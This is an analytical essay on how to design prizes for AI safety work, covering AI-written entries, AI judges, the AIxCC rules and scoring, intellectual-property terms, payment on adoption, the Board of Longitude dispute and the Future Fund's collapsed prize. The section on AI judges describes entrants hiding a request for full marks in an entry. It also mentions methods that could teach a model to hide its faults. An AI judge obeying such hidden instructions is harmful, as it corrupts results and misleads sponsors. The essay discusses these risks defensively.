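A safety sponsor that wants a proof or a working monitor has little reason to care whether a person or a machine produced it, as long as the judges can check it. If the sponsor is looking for talent, the author matters a great deal. After the Berkeley distillation contest, people asked for the winners' details to invite them to events. They would learn little about an entrant from an essay written mostly by AI. Judges could interview the finalists about their work, which would be more reliable than detecting AI writing from the text.

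When essays take little effort to write, judges also have more of them to read. At half an hour each, reading the 135 essays in the AI Worldviews Contest once would take about 68 hours, and reading ten times as many would take 675 hours. Open Philanthropy let people submit as many essays as they liked, which would be risky now. A sponsor could limit each person to one entry, or charge a deposit and return it for any entry made in good faith.

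Judges may also reward poor AI-written work without realising it. In 2026, Google DeepMind and the contest platform Kaggle ran a contest for new tests of abilities such as learning and attention (Lothian, 2026, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*). nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* claims that critics called one of the top winners "blatant AI slop". This is weak evidence, since critics' opinions do not establish how the entrant produced the work or whether it deserved to win.

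### AI systems as judges

A sponsor with thousands of entries may want AI systems to judge them too. Averaging 100 scores from the same model would not remove errors that come from its training, because those errors recur each time. If the model's errors were as large as those of the single judge in the earlier example, and all of them recurred, the winner's average quality would stay at 1.8. Models from different companies might make more varied errors, although they learn from much of the same text.

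Entrants could also run the same model themselves and revise their work until it scored well, a weakness that public leaderboards share. Keeping the choice of model secret would help, but entrants could still practise on similar models.

Some entrants might try to manipulate an AI judge directly. One winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize showed that larger models were more likely to follow an instruction hidden in text they were only supposed to copy. An entrant could hide a request for full marks in the same way, so the sponsor would have to test whether the judge follows such requests before launch.

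A model is probably safest to use in the first round, to remove entries that are incomplete or off topic. Experts could read a random sample of the rejects to see what the model missed. If they read 50 and found two that belonged on the shortlist, the sponsor could expect about 40 such mistakes in every 1,000 rejects, but the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 10 or 100.

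## Who owns, sees and uses the winning work

Even if a contest picks the right winner, the public may be unable to use the work, because the winner might keep it secret or release it in a form that only its authors can run. The sponsor therefore has to settle in the rules who will own the work, who may see it and what happens to it after the award.

### Terms for the rights

A licence is permission to use something someone else owns. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, use and change the code, sometimes on conditions such as crediting the author. Work in the public domain has no owner, so nobody can set conditions on its use.

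| Term | Effect on entry | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant keeps all the rights | Attracts companies that hope to sell the result | Others must pay, and the owner may refuse them |
| The sponsor gets a licence | Puts off few entrants if they can still sell to others | The sponsor can use the work, but other people may not be able to |
| The entrant must make the work open source | Puts off companies that would earn more by keeping it secret | Anyone can use the work if they follow the licence |
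| The work enters the public domain | Also puts off entrants who want a legal right to credit | Anyone can use the work for any purpose |

An open-source condition costs some entrants much more than others. A company that expects to earn $3 million by selling its program will not give that up for a $1 million prize, while a university group with no plans to sell loses nothing by publishing. The sponsor could raise the prize or let the winner sell the program for two years before releasing it, though that wait could be a serious drawback in AI safety.

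If an AI company sponsors a prize and only it is licensed to use the winning work, that work may make the company's own systems safer but will not do the same for its rivals' systems. A winner who keeps the rights has a reason to improve qualities that the contest did not test, although that reason is weak when the method is easy to copy.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used an open-source condition. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) divided a purse of $29.5 million between three stages:

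| Stage | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small business competition, early 2024 | Up to seven of $1 million | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | Up to seven of $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

More than 70% of the prize money was available before the final. The small businesses competed by submitting papers of up to 20 pages about what they planned to build, so their $1 million prizes were close to grants.

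A small business could take its $1 million without publishing any code. To accept a semifinal prize and go on to the final, a team had to agree to release its systems from both rounds under a recognised open-source licence within two weeks of the final. If it did not, DARPA could release them itself. Teams did not have to release anything they had owned before the contest, or any commercial products their systems relied on.

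DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required teams that had trained their own AI models to publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Teams could keep the training data private, but the organisers had to be able to obtain it and reproduce the model.

Companies entered despite the condition, though nobody knows how many stayed away because of it. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organisers, classifies three of the seven finalists as industry teams, three as academic and one as mixed. The exemption for commercial products also limited what the public received. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so most people who download one of the systems will still have to pay an AI company to run it as its makers did.

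### How AIxCC scored useful work

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. They based the points on how much work each result would save the people who maintain such programs:

- A team earned up to 2 points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program crash.
- It earned up to 6 points for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working.
- It earned up to 1 point for judging correctly whether a warning about a possible flaw was right.
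- It earned up to 7 points for correctly linking a proof, a repair and a warning that concerned the same flaw, but an incorrect link cost it points.

The value of proofs, repairs and judgements fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each team's total for a program by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that immediately proved a flaw, repaired it and linked the two earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. If it had also submitted three useless repairs, half of its six submissions would have been wrong, and its score would have fallen to 11.25.

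This penalty was mild for most teams but decided second place. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Theori submitted many invalid repairs and finished with 210.7 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Losing second place cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points.

The rules barred teams from sharing their methods during the contest, but the organisers used all the teams' results to score repairs. A repair had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw, so a team could lose points for a weak repair because a rival had found another way to trigger the same flaw.

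DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), compared with 37% in the semifinal. They repaired 43 (68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found). The average cost was about $152 per task.

Some repairs that pass automatic tests are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler AI repair tools on the planted flaws and had experts review the results. Among repairs that passed every automatic check, 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's were faulty. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours. They put the rate for the more accurate contest systems at 16% to 21%. Users therefore need to review the repairs these systems make.

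### What people have adopted since

Four AIxCC teams released their systems on the day of the results, and DARPA later announced that all seven teams had released theirs. The *Open Source Archive* also contains the contest's test problems and infrastructure.

The licences allowed anyone to use the systems, but the systems were hard to run. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit for the final, and designed its system for that budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that a lone developer needs a cheap system that runs on one machine. Trail of Bits (2025) released a version of its system, Buttercup, that it said could run on a laptop. But more than six months after the final, most of the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on its own infrastructure.

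A project called OSS-CRS aims to fix this by giving the systems a common way to run. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced that the Open Source Security Foundation would host it. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, lists what three of the teams have found since the contest:

| Team | Flaws found | What maintainers have done |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | Confirmed 43 and repaired 36 |
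| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | Repaired 9 and confirmed 8 more |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, of which 12 were in the Linux kernel and related software | Not given |

These results are useful, but the original teams produced them, so they do not show that open-source maintainers have begun to run the systems themselves.

After the final, DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, added $1.4 million, or $200,000 per team, to help teams integrate their systems into important software. The addition was less than 5% of the original purse. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers plan for adoption with maintainers from the start and add a track with a small computing budget.

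### Entries that are risky to publish

A system that finds flaws can help an attacker as well as a defender. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that releasing the systems would give defenders an advantage in finding and repairing flaws quickly. The strongest argument for release is that well-funded attackers can build such tools anyway, while the volunteers who maintain much open-source software cannot. But a sponsor cannot withdraw an open release, and users can later connect the system to a more capable language model. A sponsor should therefore consider what a system could do with better models, as well as what it did in the contest.

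The organisers were more cautious with the real flaws that the systems found alongside the planted ones. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste, who works for the non-profit that managed the disclosures, reports that specialists reproduced 27 possible flaws and took the verified ones to the maintainers. Some turned out not to be security problems, and maintainers had already fixed others. By checking first, the specialists avoided sending false reports to volunteer maintainers, who already receive too many.

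Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest encouraged entrants to post their essays publicly, but asked them not to post any that contained "infohazardous material", meaning information that could cause harm if it spread. Open Philanthropy's staff could read every submission, and entrants could request a more secure way to submit, though Open Philanthropy expected few or no essays to need one.

Open Philanthropy let entrants keep dangerous essays private and still win, though a private essay had fewer readers. This rule leaves the entrant to decide what is dangerous, and someone who misjudges the risk may post the essay before any judge has read it. A safer rule would keep every entry private until a reviewer had cleared it. Spending ten minutes checking each of the contest's 135 essays would have taken about 22 hours.

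How long an entry should stay private depends on whether anyone can fix the problem it describes. Once maintainers have repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, publishing the details does little harm. If an entry describes a dangerous method that nobody can block, waiting a few months doesn't make it safer to publish, and the sponsor may have to keep it private permanently.

When the winning entry is secret, outsiders cannot catch mistakes in it or tell whether the judges favoured a friend. A reader found the apparent flaw in one of the Inverse Scaling Prize's logic tasks only because the organisers had published the task. Secrecy also means less recognition for the winner. Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive subjects, partly because publicity is one of the main things a prize has to offer.

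A sponsor could publish the winner's name, the prize amount and a general description of the work, and let a small group read the full entry. At least one member of that group should be independent of the sponsor and free to object in public. The sponsor could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the entry, so that anyone who sees the text later can confirm it is the one the judges rewarded. Even with these measures, the wider field could not judge whether the work deserved to win.

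Paying for dangerous findings may also encourage people to look for more of them. But if the sponsor refuses to pay, someone who has already found one may publish it elsewhere or sell it. It is therefore sensible to limit a contest to weaknesses that the sponsor or its partners can fix.

### Paying when somebody uses the work

The slow adoption of the AIxCC systems illustrates a general problem with contests. The economist Heidi Williams argues in *Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2012) that demonstrating a technology is not the same as getting it adopted. People benefit from a technology only when somebody uses it, so a team can meet a contest's target without changing much outside the contest.

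A sponsor can respond by making part of the prize depend on use. For example, it could pay a winning team $200,000 at once and $100,000 for each of the first eight software projects that used its system for a year. The team could still earn $1 million, but it would have a reason to write clear instructions and fix faults. The sponsor would have to check that the projects used the system and had not merely installed it as a favour.

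Under a proposal on the forum LessWrong, AI companies would agree in advance to pay outside inventors for safety methods the companies use. A company would owe money once it had used a method for at least three months, in a product at or near AGI, without apparent misalignment or other safety problems. The prizes would total at least $10 million, perhaps $2 million from each of five companies, and one team could win at least $5 million. Three independent judges would decide how to divide the money.

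The companies would pay only for methods they found worth using, and nobody would have to define a solution to alignment beforehand. But the proposal depends on companies honestly reporting what they use inside systems outsiders cannot inspect. Its author argues that the sums are small compared with the profits from AGI, and that companies would want to avoid bad publicity. If a lie would save a company $2 million and discovery would cost it $50 million, lying would save it money on average only if the chance of discovery was below 4%.

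Admitting that it had used a method could also show a company's rivals how its system works. The proposal excludes methods that a company had already developed privately, so a company could claim, perhaps sincerely, that its engineers had the idea first. Companies could guard against such disputes by making cryptographic commitments to their existing methods before the contest opened. They could also pay their $2 million into a shared fund at the start, with any unused money going to later prizes, so that they would save nothing by denying that they had used a method.

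Three months is also too short to reveal many faults. Suppose a faulty method takes two years on average to cause visible trouble, and the trouble is equally likely to begin at any time. The chance that it appears within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), which is 12% after three months, 39% after one year and 78% after three years. Under the three-month rule, companies would pay for 88% of such methods.

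The proposal acknowledges that three months without trouble would not prove that a system was aligned. A longer wait would help, except with a method that taught a model to hide its faults. Three months without trouble would also be weak evidence that the method had any effect. If 95% of similar products would have had no visible trouble without the method, the judges would need a comparison to show that it made a difference.

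Methods that improve both performance and safety are the hardest case for the proposal. The proposal excludes any advance that a company uses to improve performance rather than safety, but reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both. A company could avoid paying by saying that it adopted a method for performance, which the inventor could dispute. The judges could measure both effects and pay only for the gain in safety, but they would need access to the company's systems.

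For methods that raise both, the companies could also decide, in consultation with the judges, that admitting to using one was too risky, and the inventor might then receive nothing. This gives the companies a say in whether they have to pay. A confidential payment would protect the information and still reward the inventor.

Payment on use also works only if companies adopt useful methods. A company has little reason to adopt a safety method that makes its product slower or more expensive, even if the public would benefit greatly. Under the LessWrong proposal, a company that adopted the method would also have to pay a prize. An outside sponsor could avoid this problem by paying both the inventor and the company that adopts the method.

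### Buying verification hardware in advance

An advance market commitment is a stronger form of payment on use, because the sponsor itself promises to buy. Delaney suggests one for the devices that would stop chips in data centres from training AI models.

The sponsor would first publish a specification covering security, cost and effect on speed, then sign the purchase contract and set the money aside. Once an independent laboratory confirmed that a device met the specification, the manufacturer could deliver and collect payment.

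Suppose the device costs $40 million to develop, with a 50% chance of success, and $500 per unit to make. The sponsor promises to buy 100,000. To break even on average, the manufacturer must earn $80 million above production costs if it succeeds, or $800 per device. The price must therefore be at least $1,300, for a total of $130 million.

The promise has to be binding because the manufacturer spends the $40 million first. Once a working device exists, the manufacturer would rather sell it for $600 than not sell it at all, so a buyer that was free to renegotiate could insist on that price. A manufacturer that expected this would never start.

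The usual precedent, the $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines, encouraged manufacturers to supply more of a vaccine that already existed. That is easier than inventing one, so the precedent does not show that a commitment can lead to an invention. Critics also question its value for money. By one estimate it cost $4,722 for each child's life saved, which is expensive compared with other vaccine programmes.

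The vaccine also had willing users, whereas the owner of a data centre has little reason to want a device that stops its chips from training AI models. Governments would therefore probably have to require the device by law or international agreement. If they did not, the sponsor could end up with 100,000 devices that nobody would install. The sponsor could agree to pay only for installed devices, but the manufacturer would then bear the risk that governments might not require them. If there were only a 50% chance that they would, the break-even price would rise from $1,300 to $2,100.

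Somebody might also find a way round the device after it passes the laboratory's tests. The sponsor could buy 10,000 devices first, and the other 90,000 only if the first batch survived a year of attempts to defeat it. At $1,300 each, the first batch would recover only $8 million of the $40 million development cost, so the sponsor would have to commit in advance to buying the rest if the first batch survived.

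## Who controls the prize

In most private contests, the sponsor or its administrator has the power to set the goal, change the rules, appoint the judges, hear appeals and release the money.

| Power | Who usually holds it | Main risk for entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The sponsor, sometimes with expert advice | The goal favours a method or product the sponsor already prefers |
| Changing the rules | The sponsor or administrator | A change makes finished work worthless |
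| Appointing judges | The sponsor or administrator | The judges have a stake in the result |
| Hearing appeals | The original judges, or nobody | Nobody corrects a mistake |
| Paying | The sponsor | The sponsor refuses to pay or runs out of money |

Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for a contest to write test questions, organisers from the Center and Scale AI judged the entries. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, also sponsored the prizes. Its employees and contractors could not win, but the judges' decisions were final, so an entrant who suspected a mistake could complain only to the judges themselves. Entrants also had to agree that neither organisation would be liable for any damages.

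This arrangement is cheap to run and may be good enough when an entry takes a weekend. It is much riskier for someone who spends decades on a problem, as the winner of the largest longitude payments did.

### John Harrison and the Board of Longitude

Under the Longitude Act of 1714, the British government offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude that was "practicable and useful at sea". The full sum was for a method accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, judged the claims.

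A navigator can calculate longitude from the difference between local time and the time at a known place. The Earth turns half a degree in two minutes, so to keep the error within half a degree on a six-week voyage, a clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, set out to build a clock that accurate. The main rival was the lunar-distance method, in which a navigator works out the time from the Moon's position among the stars.

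The commissioners supported Harrison at first. By 1760 they had granted him £4,000, or 40 times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, their relations with him broke down after the first trial of his fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4.

- **1761–62:** H4 sailed to Jamaica. The Naval Historical Society of Australia puts its error at 1¼ minutes of longitude (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), against the 30 allowed. The commissioners decided that the test was not sufficient.
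- **1764:** H4 sailed to Barbados and kept time within the limit.
- **1765:** On the Board's advice, Parliament passed new terms. Harrison would get £10,000 when he explained how the watch worked. He would get the rest, less earlier payments, when other makers had shown that they could produce similar ones.
- **1766–67:** H4 did badly in a ten-month test at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich.
- **1773:** After Harrison appealed to Parliament and the King, Parliament paid him £8,750. This brought his total, including grants, to £23,065 over 36 years.

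Harrison also objected to one of the people testing his watch, Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer who favoured the lunar-distance method and ran the observations in Barbados. Harrison's son William heard on the island that Maskelyne was competing for the reward himself, and confronted him. Maskelyne then took turns with a companion to make the observations, in front of witnesses. In 1765 he became Astronomer Royal, which automatically made him a commissioner, and he later ran the Greenwich test.

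Historians disagree about whether the Board treated Harrison fairly. Oxford University Press' *How John Harrison invented the first portable precision timekeeper* (2020) argues that it did not. The Act clearly defined the test, and earlier commissioners had encouraged him to work towards it. Later commissioners demanded proof that other craftsmen could copy the watch, which the Act did not require. The full reward was less than half the cost of a large warship, so Parliament could have paid it and offered further rewards for a cheaper design.

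Oxford University Press's *The historian and the longitude* (2017) defends the Board. The Act required a practicable method but set a single voyage as the test, and a watch might pass by chance or because one exceptional craftsman had made it. The Board therefore wanted to know whether ordinary makers could build such watches at a reasonable cost. H4 never went into regular production, and the 2017 essay says the chronometers that later succeeded were quite different. The 2020 essay disputes that they were so different, because other makers developed their designs from several essential parts of H4.

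By 1765, the Board had little reason to worry that Harrison's watch had succeeded by chance. If a poor watch had a one-in-five chance of staying within the limit on one voyage, it would do so on two voyages only one time in 25. The Board had a better reason to ask whether anyone else could make the watch, since the navy needed many. But it asked this about 50 years after Parliament announced the reward, and it would also judge whether Harrison's answer was satisfactory.

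There is less evidence of personal bias. Royal Museums Greenwich (2011) found no sign that Maskelyne sought a reward after he became a commissioner, and considers it highly unlikely that he or the others plotted against Harrison. The papers of another commissioner, Viscount Barrington, suggest that the Board may have considered barring its own members from winning. Even if Maskelyne was fair, he was a poor choice to run the Greenwich test, because Harrison had reason to doubt any bad result. Observers chosen by both sides could have made the result easier to accept.

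A judge can also be under pressure from colleagues. In 1763 a separate commission examined how to make Harrison's methods public. The telescope maker James Short was the only member to side with Harrison, according to Bennett's *James Short and John Harrison* (2014). Short applied to become Astronomer Royal the next year. Lord Morton, who had sat on the same commission and was by then President of the Royal Society, opposed him, although a letter to Benjamin Franklin reported that Morton thought Short the most suitable candidate. Maskelyne got the post.

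The dispute changed how the commissioners worked. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the commissioners became a true standing board only in these years. They began to meet regularly and appointed a secretary to keep their papers in order, as they tried to defend their decisions about the money.

### Changing the rules during a contest

Modern sponsors also change rules after entrants have started work. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) compares economic theory with what happened in the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a $10 million contest for a car that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. The paper treats the governance of the award as part of a prize's design.

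According to Challenge Works' summary, theory assumes that a sponsor can define the solution in advance. The car prize's designers could measure fuel efficiency, but they also wanted a car that people would buy and companies could manufacture. The study found that such mixed goals make the rules of large prizes hard to settle, so organisers often revise them during the contest. Each revision may be sensible, but together they can make the organisers look biased.

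Changing a contest's rules partway through can look biased because it almost always helps some entrants more than others. Suppose a car contest requires a range of 200 miles and the sponsor later reduces it to 100. This helps teams with small batteries and penalises those that have already paid for large ones. If the sponsor is known to like one of the small-battery teams, outsiders can't tell whether it made the change for a good reason. The X Prize entrants together spent much more than the purse on research and development, so they had a lot to lose.

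The study covered a single contest, and the researchers relied on its organisers for access. MIT News reports that the X Prize Foundation gave permission for the study and had been on the MIT campus since 2007 through a joint laboratory. Studies by people with no such link would be useful, although the link does not show that the researchers were too kind to the organisers.

A sponsor can reduce suspicion by setting a date after which it may clarify the rules but not change them. If it must change them anyway, someone with no stake in the result should approve the change, and the sponsor should publish the reason. The sponsor could also let teams that have already built something compete under the old rules, or pay part of the cost of their wasted work.

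The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, could change the rules of its 2022 prize freely for the first two weeks. After that, it could only clarify conditions that were unclear or had "wacky unintended results". This was only a partial safeguard, because the fund itself would decide which results were wacky. The contest failed, but not because of this weakness.

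### The Future Fund's AI worldview prize

Entrants do the work before the sponsor pays, so they have to trust that the money will be there. On 23 September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved one of the fund's probabilities to a stated threshold. Larger changes to two of them would earn $1.5 million.

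| Claim | Fund's estimate | Estimate needed for $500,000 | Estimate needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

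The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of these questions or the standard critique of the fund's view. It promised that, even if nobody won a large prize, it would give three awards of $50,000 and at least three of $15,000, at least $195,000 in total.

The fund was both sponsor and judge, and the large prizes depended on whether it changed its mind. It could avoid paying $1.5 million by remaining unconvinced. It defended this arrangement by saying that it wanted to improve its own decisions about hundreds of millions of dollars. But Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions on AI risk would admit a mistake.

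As a check, the fund arranged for a company called Good Judgment to choose a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The panel would independently review some of the most popular entries. If it thought the fund had wrongly refused a large prize, the fund would pay at least $200,000 to no more than one entrant per claim. The panel gave entrants some protection, but it could not make the fund pay the full $1.5 million. Entrants could not appeal the fund's published decisions, and they had to agree that the fund's parent organisation would not be liable for any damages.

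In November 2022, before the contest closed, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying it now seemed "very unlikely" that anyone would pay the prizes. He encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

Open Philanthropy (2022) promised to accept work posted after 23 September, so people did not have to hold back what they had written. Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's contest, and hoped the new contest's much smaller prizes would encourage people to publish unfinished entries.

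Open Philanthropy offered prizes for some of the same work but did not take over the Future Fund's promises. Its prizes totaled $225,000, which was 15% of one of the Future Fund's largest prizes. It also left out the question about AGI by 2100, so someone who had spent two months on that question had no direct replacement prize.

A default like this can make later prizes more expensive. In the earlier example, an attempt costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, so the prize has to be at least $500,000. If entrants think there is also a 20% chance that the sponsor will not pay, they need

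$100,000 / (0.2 × 0.8) = $625,000.

An honest sponsor that cannot prove it will pay therefore has to offer another $125,000 to attract the same team.

### Escrow, trustees and contracts

The simplest protection is escrow, in which a third party such as a bank holds the money and releases it when the judges name a winner. If the Future Fund had put its $195,000 minimum in escrow before the launch, six people could probably still have received some prize money. But the creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money it transferred before it failed.

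The Future Fund contest also lost its judges when the team resigned. Money in escrow can't be awarded if nobody has the authority to choose a winner, so the rules should name replacement judges. The superforecaster panel could have taken over the judging, at least for the smaller prizes.

Escrow ties up the sponsor's money. If a sponsor could earn 10% a year on $10 million and the escrow account pays 4%, escrow costs the sponsor about $600,000 a year. Insurance may be cheaper for a prize that probably nobody will win. At a 5% chance of a winner, an insurer would charge somewhat more than $500,000 to cover the $10 million. But an insurer saves money when no entry qualifies, so it should have no say in the judging.

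Trustees are people with a legal duty to use money for a stated purpose. They can deal with events the rules don't cover, whereas a bank can only follow its instructions. A sponsor has to choose them carefully, because a trustee whose own institution could use the money may divert it, as the Paris Academy of Sciences did with Baron Montyon's bequest.

A binding contract mainly protects entrants against a sponsor that changes its mind. In many countries, a public offer of a reward can become a contract when somebody meets its conditions. This helps little if the rules leave every award to the sponsor's discretion, as the Future Fund's did. A contract also gives a winner little protection if the sponsor goes bankrupt, because the winner becomes one creditor among many. If creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, the winner of a $500,000 prize receives $150,000.

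Escrow makes sense for prizes of around $1 million or more, particularly if the work takes years, but not for a $5,000 essay prize. Entrants also need a precise win condition, because neither a bank nor a court can easily enforce a promise to reward whatever changes a sponsor's mind.

### Judges in a small field

A sponsor that guarantees payment still has to choose judges entrants will trust. This is hard in alignment research because the people best able to judge an idea are often working on a rival idea or on the same one.

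The AI Alignment Awards of 2022 offered prizes for work on goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do the wrong thing in new situations. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. The judges were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, who all worked on alignment.

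When the organisers announced the contest on an online forum, one reader objected that the panel would look very strange to machine-learning researchers. In a quick search, he found only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among the four judges. He knew Ngo, respected his work and expected the panel to judge well. But he worried that outsiders would think the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and still could not persuade a single senior researcher to take part.

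A second reader, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected the judging to be fair, but thought that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would together put off established researchers. He thought the Inverse Scaling Prize had partly avoided this with more measurable criteria, a larger and more varied panel, and outside reviewers.

The organisers replied that they had chosen people who understood the two problems. Langosco was first author on the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author on an early and influential paper on corrigibility. Several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans before the launch, and none had called them extremely strange. The contest was not mainly for established researchers. The organisers accepted that precise criteria and a more varied panel would be better, other things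 being equal, but thought researchers had not yet defined these problems well enough for precise criteria. They also invited suggestions for more judges.

The first reader was not convinced. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his own laboratory would react badly to the panel, and said the problem was relatively easy to fix. Neither side had survey evidence, so it is hard to say how many potential entrants the panel put off.

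Both sides mostly discussed credentials, though the organisers' defence also raises the question of bias. Someone who helped define a problem is well placed to notice when an entry misunderstands it, but may also be slow to accept that the definition is wrong or that a rival approach works better. Maskelyne's knowledge of astronomy qualified him to judge longitude methods, but he was also committed to one of them.

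Excluding everyone with a stake would leave too few judges who understand the entries. A sponsor can instead ask judges to declare their own research, collaborators and students, and to stay out of decisions about closely related entries. This requires spare judges. If each judge has a close tie to one entry in five, three judges picked at random will all be free of ties to a given entry only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

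Outsiders can also do part of the judging. A mathematician who has no opinion about corrigibility can check a proof, and a machine-learning researcher can check whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The specialists then only have to decide whether the result matters for alignment, and they can publish their reasons. A mixed panel would also have answered the first reader's objection.

### Companies that judge tests of their own models

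The conflict is more direct when an AI company pays people to find flaws in its own product. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a $500,000 Kaggle contest on its model gpt-oss-20b.

Durner gives a prize-winner's account of the contest in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The contest received more than 600 submissions, and organisers and jurors from leading AI companies volunteered their time. One researcher each from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the opening talks at a closing symposium. Fifteen teams, including prize-winners and honourable mentions, then presented their work.

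OpenAI had good reasons to run the contest itself, since it knew the model better than anyone and could use the findings to improve later models. But it also had an interest in which findings became prominent. A sponsor in this position could give the top prizes to clever but harmless flaws and treat a serious one as minor. Jurors from other companies reduce the risk that one firm will hide its failings, but they may share an interest in a lenient standard for the whole industry.

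Durner's account contains no evidence that this happened. One report presented at the symposium found that a flaw also affected o4-mini, another OpenAI model, a finding that a company protecting its reputation might have preferred to keep quiet. The report also included code, and anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can repeat such tests without OpenAI's help. However, Durner won a prize and enjoyed the event, and an entrant whose report the jurors had unfairly rejected might have written a very different account.

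A contest on a closed model would need more protection, because the company could change the model or withdraw access before anyone checked a disputed result. The sponsor could give a university or government institute a copy of the model that stays unchanged, for checking results. At least some of the jurors should have no ties to an AI company, and they should decide how serious each flaw is. The company's engineers could still explain how the model works and confirm whether they can reproduce the flaw.

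If a contest pays only for new flaws, the company can also reject a submission by saying its staff had already found the flaw. The company could settle such disputes by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its list of known flaws before the contest. If publishing the list itself would be risky, the company could show it only to an independent juror.

### Appeals

Sponsors often make judges' decisions final because they want to avoid long arguments and pay the winners promptly. But simple mistakes happen, such as the scoring error in the Berkeley distillation contest and the tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct programs. An organiser that discovers a mistake may correct it voluntarily, but an entrant who finds one first needs a way to have it examined.

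The rules can limit appeals to matters that somebody can check:

- an error in recording or adding up the scores;
- a faulty automatic test;
- a rule that the judges misapplied;
- a tie between a judge and an entrant that the judge did not declare.

An entrant could not appeal merely because the judges found their essay unconvincing. Someone who did not take part in the original decision should hear the appeal, and the sponsor should hold back the affected prizes until the appeal period ends. This need not take much time. If 5% of 600 entrants appealed and each case took two hours, the work would take 60 hours.

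Harrison had no such procedure. He and his supporters published pamphlets and lobbied politicians, and Parliament made its final payment eight years after the new terms of 1765. Parliament could overrule the Board, but it had also approved the terms Harrison was complaining about.

### Public prizes in the United States

A private sponsor can choose almost any goal, whereas a government agency needs legal authority and has to answer to elected politicians. The prize authority that Congress extended to all federal agencies in 2010 lets them use judges from the private sector and accept money from companies and charities. Winners must be US citizens or permanent residents, or companies incorporated and mainly based in the US.

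In February 2026, Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich proposed using this authority for AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, would have a year to set up a prize programme. Its director would control most of the important decisions:

| Power | Arrangement under the bill |
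|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The director chooses the challenges after consulting the White House science office and seeking public comments |
| Setting the rules | The director publishes targets, measures of success and methods of checking them |
| Judging | The director sets the procedures, and judges may come from the private sector |
| Paying | The director may combine public money with money from companies and charities |
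| Reporting | The director describes each winning entry to Congress within 60 days and publishes a report on the programme every two years |

The director could not take donations into account when choosing winners. This would stop a company from buying a prize for its own team, but the ban does not cover the choice of challenges, which may matter more to a donor. For example, a company that has nearly finished a tool for detecting AI-generated images would gain more from a challenge on that subject than from a friendly judge. Publishing each donation before the director chose the challenges would let others object to a challenge that favored a donor.

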